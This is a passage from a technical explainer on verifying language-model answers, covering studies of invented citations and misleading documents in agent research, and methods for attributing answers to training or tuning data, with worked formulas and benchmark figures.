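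People working alone did badly too. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of those 143 correctly. Since 120 of them contained planted errors, most of the specialists' mistakes must have involved those claims. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI systems, their accuracy reached 90.9%. In the first round, wrong AI verdicts misled them on 2.8% of the claims, while correct ones led them to fix their mistakes on 22.4%. People will probably check claims more accurately if they review evidence gathered by software than if they start from nothing.

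### References that may not exist

A model can also cite a source from memory, without having retrieved it. The checker then has three questions to answer in order:

| Question | How to check | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link, or look for the paper in a scholarly index or the case in court records. | The model invented it, or the page has gone offline. |
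| Do its details match? | Compare the title, authors, publication, year and identifier. | The model misdescribed a real source, or the paper has several versions. |
| Does it say what the answer claims? | Read the relevant passage and judge support. | The source is real but doesn't support the claim. |

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) studied invented web links. Their software tried to open each link and, if that failed, searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not.

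Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links did not open, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode was the worst on both measures. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links were dead but only 3.5% appeared to be invented, so most of the dead ones had once worked. Failure rates also varied by subject, with 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failing in medicine compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

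Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete. A real page that it never saved counts as invented, which can make the rates too high.

They then gave three models the link checker as a tool and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions:

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
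|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably underestimates. The tool could not classify some links, including those to sites that block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that share holds for all three models, between 1% and 3% of the links in the corrected answers were dead. A separate breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, which conflicts with the 0.6% in the table unless the breakdown includes links that the model later removed.

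The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead.

Academic references need more than a link check, because a model can attach the wrong authors or year to a real paper. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a system that extracts each reference from a document and compares it with already verified records. If it finds no close match, it searches the web and then, if needed, scholarly databases. The system labels a reference fake if it finds no such publication or if any important detail doesn't match. It allows for differences in how authors' names are written and for papers that first came out as preprints.

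In a test on references from real manuscripts, the checker caught 444 of 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine references. GPT-5.2 caught 366 fakes but wrongly flagged 1,379 genuine references. On an artificial test set, GPT-5.2 had flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references, so results on clean test data can be a poor guide to how a checker will perform on real bibliographies.

Even the better system needs human review. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 references, 20 of them fake, it would catch about 19 of the fakes but also flag about 50 genuine references. It also immediately accepts any reference that is similar enough to a verified record in its memory, so a fake that differs from a real reference by one word in the title might pass.

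Neither Rao and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested whether the sources supported the claims in the answers, so a reference that passes both of their checks still needs that test.

### When the reference is wrong

A page can be accurate when published and wrong later. If a checker compares this year's population figure with an old page, a correct claim will look false. An answer that was correct when the model wrote it can also look false against a newer page. Wilde and colleagues therefore gave their judges the date of each answer. *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checking systems, excludes evidence published after the claim, since a later article might reveal the verdict. Someone checking an answer for practical use should read later corrections, but note whether the facts have changed since the answer was written.

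Several pages may also repeat a single source. Suppose two publications are each wrong 5% of the time. Both would be wrong about 0.25% of the time if they gathered their information independently, but 5% of the time if one copied the other. Ten news stories based on the same press release are therefore little better as evidence than the press release alone.

Rasheed and colleagues warn that fabricated papers written with AI already appear in Google Scholar, where other systems can find, summarize and cite them. An invented study could then pass the existence test, because the checker would find it in a scholarly index. A checker should also look up whether a paper has been retracted, since people commit fraud too. Investigations at one publisher, Hindawi, led to more than 11,300 retractions by 2024.

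Generally reliable references contain errors too. Among the 30 Perplexity errors that Min and colleagues examined, one came from Wikipedia. Perplexity repeated Wikipedia's text, which said that the film *Kick* had won its director several awards. A table there listed one award, and the news article cited in the text did not support the claim of several.

Reliable sources sometimes disagree. One claim in NewsBench was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably differ on how many governments would have to say so, and how explicitly, for the claim to be true. Labeling such a claim "true" or "false" hides the dispute, so it is more useful to record the competing positions and the evidence for each.

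### One conflicting document

A single wrong document can mislead a research agent, even though such agents are supposed to compare sources. *DRNoise* (2026) tested this with 100 questions whose answers an agent had to work out from records such as ledgers, schedules and audits. One question asked which supplier had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document stated the answer, but the agent could work it out from either of two separate sets of records.

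The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that gave a wrong answer directly. For the supplier question, it was a short trade-publication review naming a different company. All the original records stayed available.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
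| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |

The agents had usually seen some of the evidence against the false answer. In one test of GPT-5.4, every run with the false document retrieved at least one truthful record, but the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. When the researchers put all the records directly in the model's input along with the false document, the model answered 91% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict once it had the records, and much of the problem came from ending the search too early. In two runs that the researchers examined closely, though, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it, so early stopping doesn't explain every failure.

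The false document's apparent authority had a limited effect. GPT-5.4 answered 12% of questions correctly whether the false claim appeared in a trade review or an official audit report. When the claim appeared in an anonymous forum post, accuracy was higher but still only 35%.

A general instruction to verify the evidence raised accuracy from 12% to 28%. Instructions that distinguished summaries from original records raised it to 64–67%, though the researchers knew about the trap when they wrote them.

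The test is deliberately hard because only the false answer is stated outright. Accuracy rose to 63% when the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer. One false page would probably do less harm for a famous fact with many accurate pages. The test is closer to questions about small companies, local events or unpublished data, where a single summary may be the easiest source to find.

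### Choosing references and stopping the search

Every rule for choosing references or ending a search prevents some errors and risks others:

| Rule | Error it risks |
|---|---|
| Prefer original records to summaries. | The records may be incomplete, or the checker may misread them. |
| Use sources that were current on the date the claim refers to. | The checker may miss a later correction or retraction. |
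| Count two sources separately only if they obtained the information independently. | The checker may dismiss real confirmation, since pages rarely explain where their facts came from. |
| Exclude low-quality websites before searching. | The only available evidence may be on an excluded site. |
| Stop at the first page that supports the claim. | A page that is wrong, outdated or copied decides the verdict. |
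| Stop at the first page that contradicts the claim. | One bad page makes a true claim look false. |
| Stop when original records settle the claim and a search for opposing evidence finds nothing credible. | The search costs more, and an error in the records themselves can remain. |
| Stop after a fixed number of searches and record "no evidence found". | A true but obscure claim remains unconfirmed, and a false one remains unrefuted. |

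Excluding websites can leave nothing to check an answer against. Under Saeed and Razniewski's strict quality criteria, 28% of subjects without a Wikipedia page had no usable web evidence.

The seventh rule seems the best default for most claims that matter, with the eighth limiting the effort spent on checking. Stopping at the first supporting page is reasonable only when an error would do little harm.

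Allowing more searches doesn't help if the checker tends to stop early. *DRNoise* describes a simplified case in which a false answer is already in view and the checker needs *m* further steps to refute it. If the checker has a probability *s* of giving up and accepting the false answer before each step, the chance that it ends with the false answer is

$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

If the checker has a 20% chance of stopping before each of four steps, it accepts the false answer 59% of the time, even if it makes no mistakes once it has all the evidence. Doubling the checker's search limit does not change this figure. The remedy is to require the checker to find the underlying records before giving a verdict, and to report "no evidence found" if it cannot.

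## Estimating how much a training example influenced an answer

A checker can test whether a model used a retrieved document by deleting the document and running the model again. The same test for a training example requires training the model again without it, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Retraining shows how much the loss on the answer changes without the example. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer's exact words. If the loss rises by 0.7, the answer has become about half as likely, so the example helped to produce it. If the loss falls, the example was making the answer less likely.

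Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate this effect for every training example, using a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to use them in machine learning.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over *n* examples. The gradient of an example's loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. With one parameter, it is the slope of the loss curve. At the minimum, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, because otherwise a small change in θ would lower the average loss further.

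If we remove one example *z*, whose gradient is $g_z$, the remaining gradients no longer cancel. Their sum divided by *n* is $-g_z/n$, and the parameters have to change until the sum is zero again.

How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters change. With one parameter, the curvature is a single number, the second derivative. With *p* parameters, it is a *p* × *p* matrix *H*, called the Hessian, which records how each slope changes with each parameter. If the curvature is roughly constant nearby, a move of Δθ changes the gradient by *H*Δθ. To cancel the leftover gradient, *H*Δθ has to equal $g_z/n$, so

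$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_z$$

The last step is to convert the move into a change in the loss on the answer. If $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of that loss, then

$$\text{change in loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

This is Koh and Liang's formula, written for the case where *z* is removed. They derive it by giving *z* a slightly larger weight in training, calculating how fast the test loss changes, and setting the extra weight to −1/*n*, which removes the example.

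The formula gives a large score when the two gradients point in similar directions, but $H^{-1}$ sets how much each direction counts. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training examples to removing *z*. A direction gets more weight if the other examples hardly constrain the parameters along it, because removing *z* lets the parameters move further that way. When Koh and Liang left out $H^{-1}$ for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, although many made it worse at this.

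### A calculation by hand

A very simple model has one parameter and always predicts that parameter's value. If it is fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with a loss of half the squared error, the best parameter is their mean, 5. On a test value of 8, the loss is ½(5 − 8)² = 4.5.

To estimate the effect of removing the 9, we need three quantities. The gradient for any number *x* is θ − *x*, so it is 5 − 9 = −4 for the removed example and 5 − 8 = −3 for the test value. The curvature is 1. The formula predicts a change of

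$$\frac{1}{3} \times (-3) \times 1 \times (-4) = 4$$

Retraining on 2 and 4 gives a mean of 3 and a test loss of ½(3 − 8)² = 12.5, which is an increase of 8. The formula has predicted only half of it. The same calculation for the other two numbers gives better estimates:

| Number removed | Predicted change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +4 | +8 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.375 |
| 2 | −3 | −3.375 |

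The error for the 9 has two equal parts. First, the formula uses a curvature that still includes the 9, so it predicts that the mean will fall by 4/3 when it actually falls by 2. Correcting this raises the estimate from 4 to 6. Second, the formula treats the test loss as linear, but the loss curves upward as the prediction moves away from 8, which adds the other 2.

Both errors shrink quickly with more data, because each example then moves the parameters less. With 100 copies of each number, the formula estimates that removing one 9 raises the loss by 0.0400, and the actual increase after retraining is 0.0402. The gap falls from half of the true effect to about half a percent of it.

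Even with three numbers, the formula ranks the examples correctly. Most tests of influence methods check only the ranking, so a method can score perfectly and still get the size of every effect wrong. These tests use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that removing an example moves the parameters only slightly. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining on a simple linear classifier, which satisfies these assumptions. Neural networks usually violate the first two. They have many sets of parameters that fit the training data about equally well, and developers normally stop training before it reaches any of them. As *Steering by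 Influence* (2026) explains, the curvature matrix may then have no inverse, in which case the formula is undefined.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, using networks small enough to calculate the curvature exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 when the networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On ImageNet, a large image collection, even retraining gave noisy results, so there was no reliable standard for judging the estimates.

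Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are mostly accurate answers to a different question. They identify three differences between what the formula describes and what retraining does:

- Retraining starts from scratch and may end at a different solution, while the formula describes a small move from the existing one.
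- To make the curvature matrix invertible, researchers add a constant to its diagonal, called damping. This acts as a penalty on moving far from the current parameters.
- If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model for reasons that have nothing to do with the missing example.

They therefore define a modified target, the proximal Bregman response function, which measures how the parameters would change if we made the model worse on one example while penalizing changes to its other predictions and to the parameters. The table shows how well influence estimates ranked the effects of removing training examples for five networks trained on handwritten digits.

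| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | Modified target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network had only 20 removals, so the individual figures are rough. Still, the estimates clearly had almost no relation to the results of retraining from scratch and a fairly strong relation to the modified target.

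Bae and colleagues consider the modified target good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It works less well for explaining where an answer came from. A high score means that pushing the trained model to forget an example would also damage the answer, but a model that had never seen the example might still have given the same answer.

### Gradient similarity: TracIn

One way to avoid the curvature matrix is to leave it out. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from what happens in a single training step. When the model trains on example *z* with step size η, its parameters move by $-\eta g_z$. The loss on the answer therefore falls by about $\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_z$, where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. TracIn adds up this quantity over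 the steps that used *z*. In practice, it uses only a few checkpoints saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, \text{test}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \; g_{\text{test}}(\theta_i) \cdot g_z(\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint *i*. Examples with a positive score are proponents of the answer and those with a negative score are opponents. In the calculation above, the 9 is a proponent of 8, while 2 and 4 are opponents.

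Leave-one-out retraining measures what would have happened without an example, while TracIn estimates how much the training steps on that example lowered the loss. When several documents state the same fact, removing one may change nothing, as with the two museum pages, but TracIn assigns influence to all of them.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabelling a tenth of the images in a training set and ranking every image by its influence on itself. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. However, the influence functions used only the network's last layer, and spotting odd examples is easier than finding the source of a particular answer. The choice of checkpoints also matters. In one test, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the final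 checkpoint, because gradients become small once the loss has levelled off.

### Projection and factored curvature: TRAK and EK-FAC

Other methods keep the curvature but reduce the computation it requires. For a model with a billion parameters, *H* would have a billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by approximating $H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ through repeated multiplication, then comparing the result with each training gradient. This is still slow and inexact for a large network.

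*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This roughly preserves dot products, so similar gradients remain similar. TRAK then treats the network as a simple linear classifier with these short lists as its inputs, and applies a formula that works well for such classifiers. The formula corrects for the removed example's own contribution to the curvature. In the calculation by hand, the equivalent correction is to divide by 1 − 1/3, which turns the predicted move of 4/3 into the true move of 2. TRAK combines scores from several trained models, so its results describe the training procedure more than any one model.

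EK-FAC uses the full gradients but approximates the curvature. It ignores interactions between layers and replaces each layer's curvature matrix with a combination of two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million between them. EK-FAC then adjusts the scale of the curvature along each of the main directions that the small matrices define. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this approach to large language models. It also used the modified target of Bae and colleagues, so an EK-FAC score does not estimate the effect of full retraining.

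### Following the training path: SOURCE, AdamW-influence and MAGIC

A language model sees its data in a particular order, and an example from the first day of training may have a different effect from the same example on the last day. EK-FAC uses only the finished model and cannot tell the two apart. Methods that follow the training path start from the step at which the model saw the example, and work out how the small change from that step passes through all the later ones:

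$$\text{change in loss} \approx \eta_t\; g_{\text{test}}^{\top} \left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_s H_s)\right] g_z$$

Here *t* is the step that used the example, *T* is the total number of steps, $H_s$ is the curvature at step *s*, and *I* is the identity matrix. In the one-parameter model, the curvature is 1, so with a step size of 0.1 each later step shrinks the change by 10%. After 20 steps, 12% of it is left. In a direction where the loss is flat, later steps don't shrink the change.

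Calculating this for every training step takes a lot of computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, which divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. It therefore needs only a few checkpoints (six in the original experiments).

Most methods of this kind also assume plain gradient descent, as the formula above does, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and uses them to scale each parameter's step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.432 to 0.825 at one of the learning rates tested.

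The remaining error comes mainly from treating each step's effect as linear. It grows with the learning rate (the size of each step) and the number of steps that follow. When Deng and colleagues tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters, AdamW-influence reached a correlation of 0.665 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.276 at a rate 12 times higher.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's weight. It treats the whole training run as one long formula, with these weights as inputs, and works backward from the test loss. This requires the intermediate models in reverse order. Storing them all would take too much space, so the software saves some checkpoints and, as *GUILD* (2026) describes, reruns the updates between them when it requires a model it didn't save.

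The calculation only makes sense if training is repeatable. Two runs on the same data normally produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, and no method can attribute that variation to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom fix these random choices so they can ask how one specific model would have changed. They also require training to be smooth, so that small changes in the weights of the examples have small and regular effects. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth, so developers have to modify them before doing the calculation.

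Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and comparing its predictions with the results of retraining. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that they tuned on instructions. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

Even an exact derivative can give an inaccurate prediction. In the calculation by hand, the derivative was exact, but the formula predicted 4 instead of 8. MAGIC works well when removing data has a nearly proportional effect.

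MAGIC's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since every new answer requires another backward pass through the entire training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by running each pass on a weighted mixture of many answers, then estimating the individual scores from a few well-chosen mixtures. The paper tests this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, far smaller than current models.

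### How researchers test the scores

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct test, but removing one example from a large training set usually has a tiny effect, which random variation between runs can hide. One remedy is to repeat the training run with the same starting point and data order, but leave the example out of the single step that used it. This measures the example's effect on one particular model.

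Another remedy is to remove many examples at once. Park and colleagues do this in the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now a standard measure. Researchers choose random groups of examples, retrain without each group, and compare the results with the method's predictions. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\sum_{i \in S_j} \hat{\Delta}_i,\;\; f(\text{all data without } S_j) - f(\text{all data})\right)$$

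where $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the predicted change in loss from removing example *i*, *f* is the loss on the test answer after training, and ρ is the rank correlation over the groups $S_1, S_2, \dots$ The final score is the average over many test answers.

For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the possible pairs give this result:

| Pair removed | Predicted change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
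| 4 and 9 | −1 + 4 = 3 | 13.5 |
| 2 and 9 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 4 | −3 − 1 = −4 | −4 |

The rankings agree, so the LDS is 1, although the first prediction is less than a quarter of the true effect.

Estimating the LDS requires retraining about 100 to 500 models. Researchers can also fit influence scores to the results of retraining on random subsets of the training data, which gives accurate scores but may require tens of thousands of models. Park and colleagues report that TRAK can match these scores with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

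Neither test specifically checks the highest-ranked examples, which are the ones a person tracing an answer would look at. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested these directly in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method briefly tunes the model toward and away from an answer, then looks for the training passages whose loss changes most. When they removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages and retrained, the loss on the answer rose more than it did after removing the top passages ranked by three other methods, including keyword search. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only four generated sentences and a small model trained on two million tokens of literature.

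### The dattri-LLM experiment

In *dattri-LLM* (September 2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same task. They further trained each of three pretrained language models on 512 sequences of Wikipedia text, each 128 tokens long, in 16 updates. They then replayed this training 50 times, leaving out a different randomly chosen sequence each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 other sequences, the queries. For each query, they correlated each method's ranking of the 50 removed sequences with the ranking from retraining, then averaged the correlations over all queries. Each method ran on one GPU with 183 GB of memory.

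| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | Out of disk space |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
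| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

The two best methods on GPT-2 were AdamW-influence and MAGIC, which took 19 and 21 minutes to score all the queries. The difference between their scores, 0.845 and 0.833, is too small to rank them because the comparison used only one training run and 50 removals. Several of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed AdamW-influence, but MAGIC's nearly identical score suggests that the test did not unfairly favor their method.

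Neither method fit in memory on the larger models. This was partly a limit of the hardware and software, since Ilyas and Engstrom had already used MAGIC on a model with two billion parameters. The lower-memory version of AdamW-influence keeps only a random selection of the entries in each layer's gradient, repeats this with ten different selections and averages the scores. With the larger selection, it took 28 seconds on GPT-2 and under three minutes on OLMo-3, and it was the most accurate method that ran on either of the larger models. But its correlation fell from 0.762 to 0.633. One reason may be that a fixed number of entries covers a smaller share of a larger layer.

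TrackStar did worst on GPT-2, but Chang and colleagues designed it to search whole pretraining corpora, where the more accurate methods are impractical.

Liu and colleagues also ran their software on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using projected EK-FAC and two simpler methods but not AdamW-influence. With projected EK-FAC on four GPUs, the largest model processed 5.6 training sequences per second. They measured only speed and memory at this size and did not check the scores against retraining. Projected EK-FAC had a correlation of only 0.303 on the 7-billion-parameter model, so there is little reason to assume its scores are accurate at 110 billion.

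### From 512 sequences to a real training set

The experiment is good evidence that the best methods can predict the effect of removing one sequence from a short period of further training. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can find where a model learned a claim. The 512 sequences contain about 65,000 tokens, roughly one part in 70 million of OLMo 2's pretraining data. All three models had learned most of what they knew before the experiment began, and none of the scores covered the earlier training data.

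The short training run also made the task easier. Deng and colleagues found that errors in the estimate increase with the number of steps, and here an error could grow over at most 15 further updates, compared with many thousands in pretraining. The researchers could check the scores only because each replay was short, and nobody can replay the pretraining of a large model 50 times to do the same.

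A method that ranks 50 random sequences well on average may still fail to find the source of an answer. In a corpus of a billion documents, a method that wrongly gave very high scores to one document in a million would put 1,000 irrelevant documents near the top of the list. The experiment also used Wikipedia passages as queries, not answers that the models had written, and it measured the loss on the whole passage, which can change without any claim changing.

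Facts also tend to appear in many documents, and the effect of removing those documents together can differ from the sum of their scores. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small language model produce toxic text. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring individual tokens worked much better, because many high-scoring documents were mostly harmless and contained only a few toxic words. A developer who wants to change a model's answer by deleting data should therefore test the deletion by retraining, at least on a smaller model, before relying on the scores.

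## Tracing an answer to tuning data

When a suspected example comes from the tuning data, retraining without it is often practical, because the tuning set is small and tuning starts from a finished model. The three tasks below need different evidence.

| Task | What to compare | What counts as good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether an answer agrees with the tuning records | The answer and the records | A record that supports or contradicts the claim |
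| Find the tuning examples behind a behavior | Models tuned with and without those examples | The behavior weakens or disappears without them |
| Decide whether tuning or pretraining is responsible | The model before and after tuning | The behavior appears only after tuning |

### Checking an answer against the records

Suppose a hospital has tuned a model on its treatment guidelines and wants to check a dose in one of the model's answers.

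1. Split the answer into claims that stand alone.
2. Search the tuning set for each claim's rarest words, such as the drug's name. Then search by meaning, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Note what role the matching text played in training. In a preference pair, the claim may be in the rejected answer, which training makes less likely. A graded task may contain no full answer at all, because the model writes its own during training.
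4. Judge whether the record supports the claim, and write down "supported", "contradicted" or "no record found".

A supporting record shows that the answer agrees with the guidelines, but the guidelines may be out of date. The model may also have known the dose before tuning.

### Why a model may not recall a record

A model may be unable to reproduce a record that is in its tuning data. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first measuring which facts a model already had. They asked an untuned version of Google's PaLM 2 each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

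| Category | Answers before tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% |

They then tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model answered separate questions most accurately after 5 to 10 passes through the data. At that point, it could reproduce most of the known facts in its tuning data but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The model needed up to 50 passes to learn them all. A developer who stops tuning when accuracy peaks will therefore have a model that cannot recall many of the new facts it was shown.

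Recall also depends on which parameters the developer trains. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. When they trained all the parameters, the model answered 95% of the questions about the unknown facts. When they trained only the attention layers, which move information between words, it answered 1% of those questions but still answered 95% of the questions about the known facts. Both models had the same tuning data, so a search of it would return the same records for each.

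### New facts can damage old ones

Once a model does learn new facts, it may start to get familiar ones wrong. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the accuracy of their tuned models on questions outside the tuning data:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the fractions of the tuning set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Learning known examples raises accuracy, and learning unknown ones lowers it by about as much. In the most extreme case, where the tuning set contained only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on highly known facts fell from 96% to 56% between the early stopping point and the end of training. Stopping early or leaving out the unknown examples avoided most of the harm.

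Kaplan and colleagues found the same effect in newer models. Accuracy on known facts outside the tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts from that data. It did not fall when the tuning data contained only known facts. The researchers reduced the drop to about 2 points by penalizing the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

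They also investigated which facts suffer. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries, giving some of them city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. After a million such facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the city-like names but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which learning a new fact changes the score of answer *y* to an old question by

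$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets are dot products, and η is the training step size. The vector $u_y$ stands for answer *y*, $u_a$ for the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ for the average of the answers the model currently predicts. The last factor measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two place names are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model toward placing Milan in Greece too, because the model represents both names as cities.

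Errors introduced by tuning can be hard to trace. If a tuned model says that Milan is in Greece, searching the tuning data for "Milan" may find nothing, and the cause may be thousands of examples that each had a small effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related earlier work, which found that names in newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

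### A false knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 claimed that its cutoff was August 2023, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) looked for the reason. A full investigation of such a case would have five steps:

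1. Ask the question in several ways to confirm that the model reliably gives the false answer.
2. Search the tuning data by words and by meaning.
3. Rank the examples by influence score, in case the search missed some.
4. Put the same questions to the model as it was before tuning.
5. Tune the model again without the suspected examples and, for comparison, without the same number of random ones.

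Ai2 relied on the second step. Ai2 used OLMoTrace, its tool for finding exact matches in training data, and found post-training examples containing the August 2023 date. It then removed content with knowledge cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model.

Word search suits this case because the claim contains a specific date that the model could hardly have worked out for itself. It is very plausible that the model learned the date from these examples, but Liu says only that it "may have learned" it from them. To confirm this, Ai2 would have had to tune the 13-billion-parameter model again without the examples. Comparing it with the 32-billion-parameter model can't isolate their effect, because the two models also differ in size and in other parts of their tuning data.

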